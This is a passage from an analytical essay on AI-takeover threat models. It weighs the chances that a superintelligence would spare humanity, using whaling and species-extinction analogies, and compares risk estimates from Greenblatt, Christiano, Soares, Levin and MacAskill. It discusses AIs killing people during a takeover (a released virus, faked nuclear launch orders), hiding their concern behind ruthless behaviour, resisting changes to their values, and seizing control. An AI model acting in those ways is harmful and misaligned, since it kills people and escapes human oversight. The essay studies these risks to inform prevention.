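Whaling is a better example of impatience than the Australian extinctions, where officials waited too long. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that a company that owned every whale might make the most money by killing them all and investing the proceeds, if whales multiplied more slowly than money in the bank. The analogy is only partial, because whalers wanted the whales themselves and a superintelligence would only want people out of its way. But in both cases, patience alone could make it worthwhile to spare the whales or the people.

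Whaling is also a good analogy for a race. After the Second World War, an international commission set a single limit each season for the whole Antarctic catch and let national fleets compete for it. A captain who spared a blue whale left it for a rival, so the fleets hunted as fast as they could. Antarctic blue whales fell from more than 200,000 before whaling to a few hundred by the early 1970s. They survived because countries eventually agreed to stop hunting them. Greenblatt has the same structure in mind, but with the condition that keeping humans alive would have to take a substantial fraction of the resources of any AI that tried it alone.

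The pipistrelle and the melomys don't fit this pattern. The Australian and Queensland governments failed to coordinate over the melomys, but neither was trying to grow faster than the other, and neither would have fallen behind by paying for a few cages.

They are a much better match for neglect. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations almost never do well at fulfilling very small wishes that need few resources and have little to do with their other work. Someone still has to notice each wish, get permission and organize the work, which can take more effort than the wish seems to justify. He considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would understand that it slightly wanted humans alive and still never act. A vast industrial expansion might put AIs in a better position than human organizations to handle such details.

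Two differences between the cases support him. A minister can attend to only a few matters in a day, whereas an AI could assign a copy of itself solely to human survival. An AI would also be more familiar with humans than most Australians were with the melomys, because people made the AI and wrote much of what it learned from. Still, the pipistrelle's last months show that a decision to protect a species can come too late. The government decided to act only eight weeks before the bat's last recorded call. If an AI's factories were heating the oceans, a late decision to protect humans might leave even less time.

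### Selection against concern

Competition could also eliminate AIs' concern for humans. Suppose many AIs share power after a takeover and each builds successors. Some care slightly about humans and others don't. If the ones that spend nothing on humans grow faster, they will make up a larger share of each generation, until hardly any AIs care about humans. This can happen without any AI intending it, just as animals that breed well in zoos come to outnumber those that don't.

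How quickly this happens depends on how much the caring AIs give up. Suppose two groups of AIs start out equal, and the caring group uses a share *c* of its capacity for growth to help humans. By the time the other group has doubled *n* times, the caring group will be behind by a factor of 2^(*cn*). Growing from one square kilometer of solar panels to the energy of every star within reach would take about 124 doublings. If *c* is a billionth, the caring group ends up less than a ten-millionth behind, so this kind of competition would barely reduce the concern for humans.

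A pause early in the race is far more dangerous. If AI industry doubles every seven months, a group that stops for one month to move people into shelters ends up about 10 percent smaller than a rival that carries on. If industry doubles every month, it ends up half the size. The rival might be able to use that lead to take complete control, and the concern for people would then disappear in a single step. Selection is therefore most likely to remove this concern early in the race, which is also when people most need it.

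AIs could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, since nobody loses ground if everyone stops for the same month. Superintelligences might have ways of making such agreements that humans lack, such as inspecting one another's code or merging into a single AI with a compromise between their goals. An endless race would waste resources, so they would probably learn to cooperate eventually, but this might be only after none of them still cared about humans. One AI could also gain such a large lead that it had no need to compete, and its own values would then determine whether it preserved humanity.

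A patient AI might preserve its concern for humans by hiding it. It could behave as ruthlessly as its rivals until it was secure and then act on that concern, but by then all the humans might be dead.

Readers of Nesov's essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* debated whether competition favors the greedy. One pointed out that the head of a trillion-dollar company is generally less ruthless than a mid-level drug dealer, so the most selfish strategy doesn't always win. Another replied that states and laws restrain people, and that AIs would need a similar society. The history of whaling supports this reply, since blue whales recovered only after governments restrained the fleets.

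### Nesov's argument from technological maturity

Nesov thinks extinct species are a misleading guide to how a superintelligence would treat humans. He argues that species now come under pressure because ignorance, poor coordination or the damage the animals do makes them hard to protect. An AI with fully developed technology would have none of these problems. Only matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe would limit it, and keeping humans safe and well would take a tiny fraction of that matter. It would also be too strong for humans to threaten.

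He accepts that the AI must still care a little about humans. He expects that if a civilization of intelligent octopuses already existed, most people would not want to let it die out or suffer if preventing this took almost no resources and was completely safe. Training on human writing, or a partly successful attempt to teach an AI human values, might leave the AI with about that much regard for humans. He thinks this regard would last if AIs could keep both their own values and their descendants' from drifting.

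The pipistrelle fits much of this account. Officials hesitated because they didn't know why the bats were dying or whether they could catch and breed them safely, and a superintelligence would know such things. But the program would have cost each Australian only about 2 cents a year, so the case is also evidence that a low cost alone isn't enough. The octopuses have an advantage over the bat, because a civilization under the sea would fascinate nearly everyone. Nesov makes the related point in the comments that governments and billionaires leave many problems unsolved because they can't afford to solve every problem of the same kind, whereas there is only one humanity to save.

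A critic answered that humans have a bad record with indigenous peoples and with species they didn't care enough about, and asked why AIs trained on human data would do better. The critic distinguished wanting something from wanting it enough to make it happen. Nesov agreed that his argument fails unless humanity matters enough to the superintelligences in charge, and that needing few resources makes protection more likely only up to a point.

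His octopus example also assumes that helping takes almost no resources and is completely safe, which would be true only once AIs had an overwhelming advantage. Nesov says the remaining risk of extinction lies in the period before then, when AIs might also kill people to take over. He thinks this period could last longer than people usually expect. The first human-level AIs would face the same problem humans do, since a more powerful AI might not share their values. They might therefore stop anyone from building one until they knew how to do it safely. Such a pause would give AIs time to learn to cooperate before any of them could remake the planet.

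One reader found this unlikely and expected any AI of that kind to want faster progress. The pause requires AIs to prefer their present values to whatever a smarter successor might value, and the reader saw no reason to assume they would. Larger language models do express a stronger preference against changes to their own values, which is a little evidence for Nesov's view, but that preference is far from a willingness to hold back a whole industry.

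The same reader called the arrangement Nesov describes a "very fragile equilibrium". On this view, humans would die out, quickly or slowly, if the AIs valued them slightly less than the resources humans use, and would get a real share of power if the AIs valued them slightly more, so humanity would end up safe but powerless only by coincidence.

The range between those outcomes is wider than the reader suggests. Leaving Earth intact would probably take less than a billionth of a superintelligence's resources. Suppose humans would begin to have real influence if it gave them a thousandth. Its concern for them could then vary by a factor of a million and still leave them safe but powerless. This arrangement looks fairly stable for a patient AI with no rivals. In an early race it would be as fragile as the reader says, because an AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources for humans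 would easily spare Earth in the long run, but would not fall 10 percent behind a rival to do so.

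## Estimates of human survival after an AI takeover

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that an AI takeover would kill about half the people alive at the time and had about a 25 percent chance of killing everyone. He reached these figures by guessing a probability for each step of the argument. There have been no takeovers to check his guesses against, and one reader doubted that anyone knows enough to give a numerical estimate. Writing out the steps is still useful because it shows which guesses affect the result most.

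### From slight concern to 25 percent

Greenblatt begins with deaths from industrial expansion. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because someone else would compensate them. He sees around a 20 percent chance that a small motivation would not be enough, for reasons such as impatience and racing. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, or about a 70 percent chance that the motivation exists and is enough.

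He then lowers the 20 percent to 15 because he sees perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AIs would devote more than a thousandth of their resources to keeping humans alive, which would overcome most of the obstacles. That raises the 68 percent to 72, and the possibility that some AIs might not want to expand quickly raises it a little more. This leaves about a 25 percent chance that industry would kill a large fraction of people.

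| Cause of death | Chance of extinction (guess) | Wider harm (guess) |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die; about 30% of people dead on average |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people dead on average |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people dead on average |

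The three extinction figures add up to 24 percent. If the risks are independent and can overlap, the combined risk is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22 percent. Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he expects 35 percent of people to die on average, which adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about half of all people. He doesn't show how he gets the 35 percent, but his other guesses imply nearly the same figure if the causes of death are independent.

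### How much depends on trade

Species conservation is evidence about whether an AI would care about humans, but Greenblatt's 85 percent estimate also takes trade into account. The AI might trade with any aliens it met. It might also take part in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each predict what the other wants and act as if they had made a deal. Greenblatt thinks humans could be kept alive this way even if only a tiny fraction of all the powerful beings that exist wanted it, provided they spent a fair amount on it.

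In a later comment on the Redwood Research notes, he separated the two motives. He estimated a roughly 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough about keeping humans alive for its own sake to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it. By Ord's limit, a ten-billionth covers a delay of six to seven months, which is probably enough to move people into shelters but might not be enough to leave Earth intact.

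Greenblatt put the chance that trade would justify the same spending at about 75 percent, provided the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If those conditions held and the two motives were independent, the chance of having at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84 percent, close to his original 85. The combined chance is lower than that because the conditions might not hold and because the motives are correlated. Greenblatt agrees that they are, since both depend on how common it is for minds to care about weak agents.

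The table shows how the estimate for industrial expansion changes with the first input. It keeps Greenblatt's 15 percent chance that the motivation would not be enough and leaves out his small allowance for AIs that don't expand quickly.

| Chance that the motivation exists | Whose guess | Exists and is enough | Does not exist or is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Greenblatt, concern or trade | 72% | 28% |
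| 35% | Greenblatt, concern alone | 30% | 70% |
| 15% | A skeptical reader's upper limit, concern or trade | 13% | 87% |

If concern were the only thing protecting people, mass death from industry would therefore be more likely than not by Greenblatt's own guess. The skeptical reader gave about 1 percent to concern learned in training, 1 percent to trade with humans elsewhere in a larger reality, and 5 to 10 percent to aliens. The reader argued that alignment work good enough to make an AI care about humans in an undistorted way would probably also have prevented the takeover. This argument is persuasive if concern comes only from deliberate alignment, but Greenblatt expects ordinary commercial training to produce a little of it.

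Greenblatt has also changed his guesses. Elsewhere in the comments he called slight kindness roughly 50 percent likely. In the comment where he gave 35 percent, he raised the chance that industry would kill more than half of all people, or do something as bad as death to them, from 25 percent to perhaps 35. He also gave a 25 percent chance of something "effectively like extinction", without saying whether he meant from industry alone. If he meant industry alone, adding the other two causes brings the total chance of extinction to 34 percent. If he meant all causes, his original total has not changed.

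### Deaths during the takeover

An AI with slight concern for humans might still kill them to take over. Suppose releasing a deadly virus would raise its chance of success from 98 to 99 percent. Sparing people would then mean giving up a hundredth of everything it hoped to gain. An AI willing to give up only a billionth, which is ten million times less, would spare them only if the virus improved its chances by less than a billionth.

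The same reasoning applies after a takeover if the AI's control is incomplete. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Greenblatt accepts that killing most people might make an AI in this position more secure. Christiano's view that guarding humans would take almost no resources is more plausible for an AI with overwhelming power than for one that has only just won.

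Conservation offers no close parallel, because nobody has had to decide whether to spare a species that might defeat them. Some protected animals are dangerous, and in 2018 officials in India had a tigress shot after blaming her for 13 deaths. But India could keep protecting tigers because tigers could not take over the country.

Greenblatt guesses that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people, based partly on human coups, which usually kill a small part of a country's population. Several commenters objected that coup leaders want people to rule and foreign countries to trade with, while an AI might need neither. Greenblatt answered that regimes living off mineral wealth need few of their citizens either. The commenters' argument is stronger, since even those regimes suffer if other countries stop buying their minerals.

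His other argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the AI needing people. If humans trust an AI with a little more power each month, it has a lot to lose from an attack that could unite them against it. He says that in the *AI 2027* scenario, killing people earlier would only have risked a stronger response, and by the time the AI did kill them, it hardly needed to. An AI might also want human allies for a while, and killing 90 percent of people might help it little more than killing 30 percent.

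This favors patience only if the AI can safely wait. A weaker AI would have more reason to kill, and so would one that expected a rival to strike first. Having many rogue AIs in different situations would make it more likely that at least one could gain from starting a pandemic. Failed takeovers could also kill many people. One commenter thought an AI might trigger a nuclear war, perhaps by faking launch orders. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the commenter conceded that his information on nuclear winter was out of date.

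### Other estimates

Christiano's 2023 estimate is close to Greenblatt's. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he said that an AI takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of killing billions. He later explained that, besides indifference, this figure included fighting during the takeover, AIs that cared a little but failed to coordinate, and AIs that preferred humans to be dead.

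Soares was more pessimistic, though less certain than his reputation suggests. He had not tried to quantify his confidence that an AI's way of caring would leave people dead, and was not sure he would go above 90 percent. That figure covers only whether an AI's caring would keep people alive, so it is not directly comparable to Greenblatt's figure for extinction from all causes. Soares also gave it before he partly changed his mind later in the exchange with Christiano.

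More recent estimates differ at least as much. In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, *John Clark Levin's Shortform* estimates that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average, though Levin expects either very few deaths or nearly total extermination. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to eliminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies also tend to limit deaths until they fail, after which deaths rise sharply. He compares this pattern to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

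Levin gives a reason to think intermediate outcomes are less likely, but doesn't show which extreme is more likely. His 89 percent figure seems to depend on what he counts as a takeover. Without assuming a takeover, he gives a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8 percent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent. He doesn't show how he gets from these figures to 89 percent, but they produce that result if the first two groups are all takeovers, half of people die in the second, and the third contains no takeovers. The average would then exclude takeovers that kill almost nobody, which Greenblatt considers quite possible.

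The philosopher William MacAskill gave a much more hopeful estimate in May 2026, in the comments on Michelle Hutchinson's essay *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). He thinks that if AI disempowers humanity, the human species has a better than 50 percent chance, and perhaps 80 percent or more, of continuing past 2100. He estimates that all of current civilization uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so it would be enough for a few AIs to have a slight reason to keep some humans, such as nostalgia, a promise made to win human allies, or a wish to run experiments on people.

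MacAskill's 80 percent is close to the 75 percent chance of survival implied by Greenblatt's estimate, but it is compatible with far more deaths, because the species would continue even if only 40,000 people lived. He is also considering a wider range of cases, since he expects that in most of them people would feel "pretty fine" about losing power. In the same discussion, the commenter Linch agreed with Levin that a death rate below 5 percent or above 95 percent is more plausible than one around 35 percent.

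Figures in the news usually give the overall chance of human extinction rather than the chance of extinction if an AI takes over. For example, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. If takeover were the only route to extinction, a 10 percent risk of extinction would imply a 40 percent risk of takeover if a takeover had a 25 percent chance of killing everyone, but only about a 10 percent risk if that chance were 99 percent.

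### Whether the answer changes what to do

Greenblatt doesn't think his estimate should affect many decisions. He says someone who moved from expecting 25 percent of people to die in a takeover to expecting 90 percent should probably act much as before, because the survivors would still have lost control of the future, which would probably be much worse as a result. Levin agrees, though his estimate is much higher. Soares says that in a half-hour talk he usually tries to convince people only that the chance of an existential catastrophe within 20 years is above 5 percent.

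Christiano thinks losing control of the future with a 50 percent chance of dying is about 70 percent as alarming as losing control with a 90 percent chance of dying. If the alarm from losing control and the alarm from the risk of death simply add up, his estimate implies that losing control alone is a little under half as alarming as certain death. The 70 percent figure would be 56 percent for someone who cared only about staying alive and 100 percent for someone who cared only about the long-term future.

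One participant objected that a 95 percent chance of death should be nearly twice as alarming as a 50 percent chance. People who expect to die of old age unless AI transforms medicine might accept the lower risk rather than pause AI development indefinitely. The participant also worried that readers would imagine the other 50 percent as a small utopia. Christiano replied that even if the lower risk were half as alarming, the difference would matter much less than whether people believe a takeover could happen at all. Another commenter said, similarly, that they would take the same precautions whether their house had a 30 or an 80 percent chance of flooding that week.

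When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control to AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He wrote that "most people could die" if humanity lost control of a superintelligence. Combining the 15 percent with his 2023 figure gives a 7 to 8 percent risk that humanity loses control within three years and billions die. If a takeover were 99 percent likely to kill billions, that risk would be about 15 percent. The difference is large when counted in lives, but either figure would justify enormous efforts to prevent a takeover.

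The estimates matter more to people choosing between different kinds of preventive work. Hutchinson describes longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, shifting their attention from extinction risks to risks such as a small group of people using AI to seize power. MacAskill sees AI safety as a question of who guides the future, partly because he thinks the species is likely to survive. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts without preventing an eventual takeover. Such measures would be worth much less if the AI that finally succeeded were nearly certain to kill everyone.
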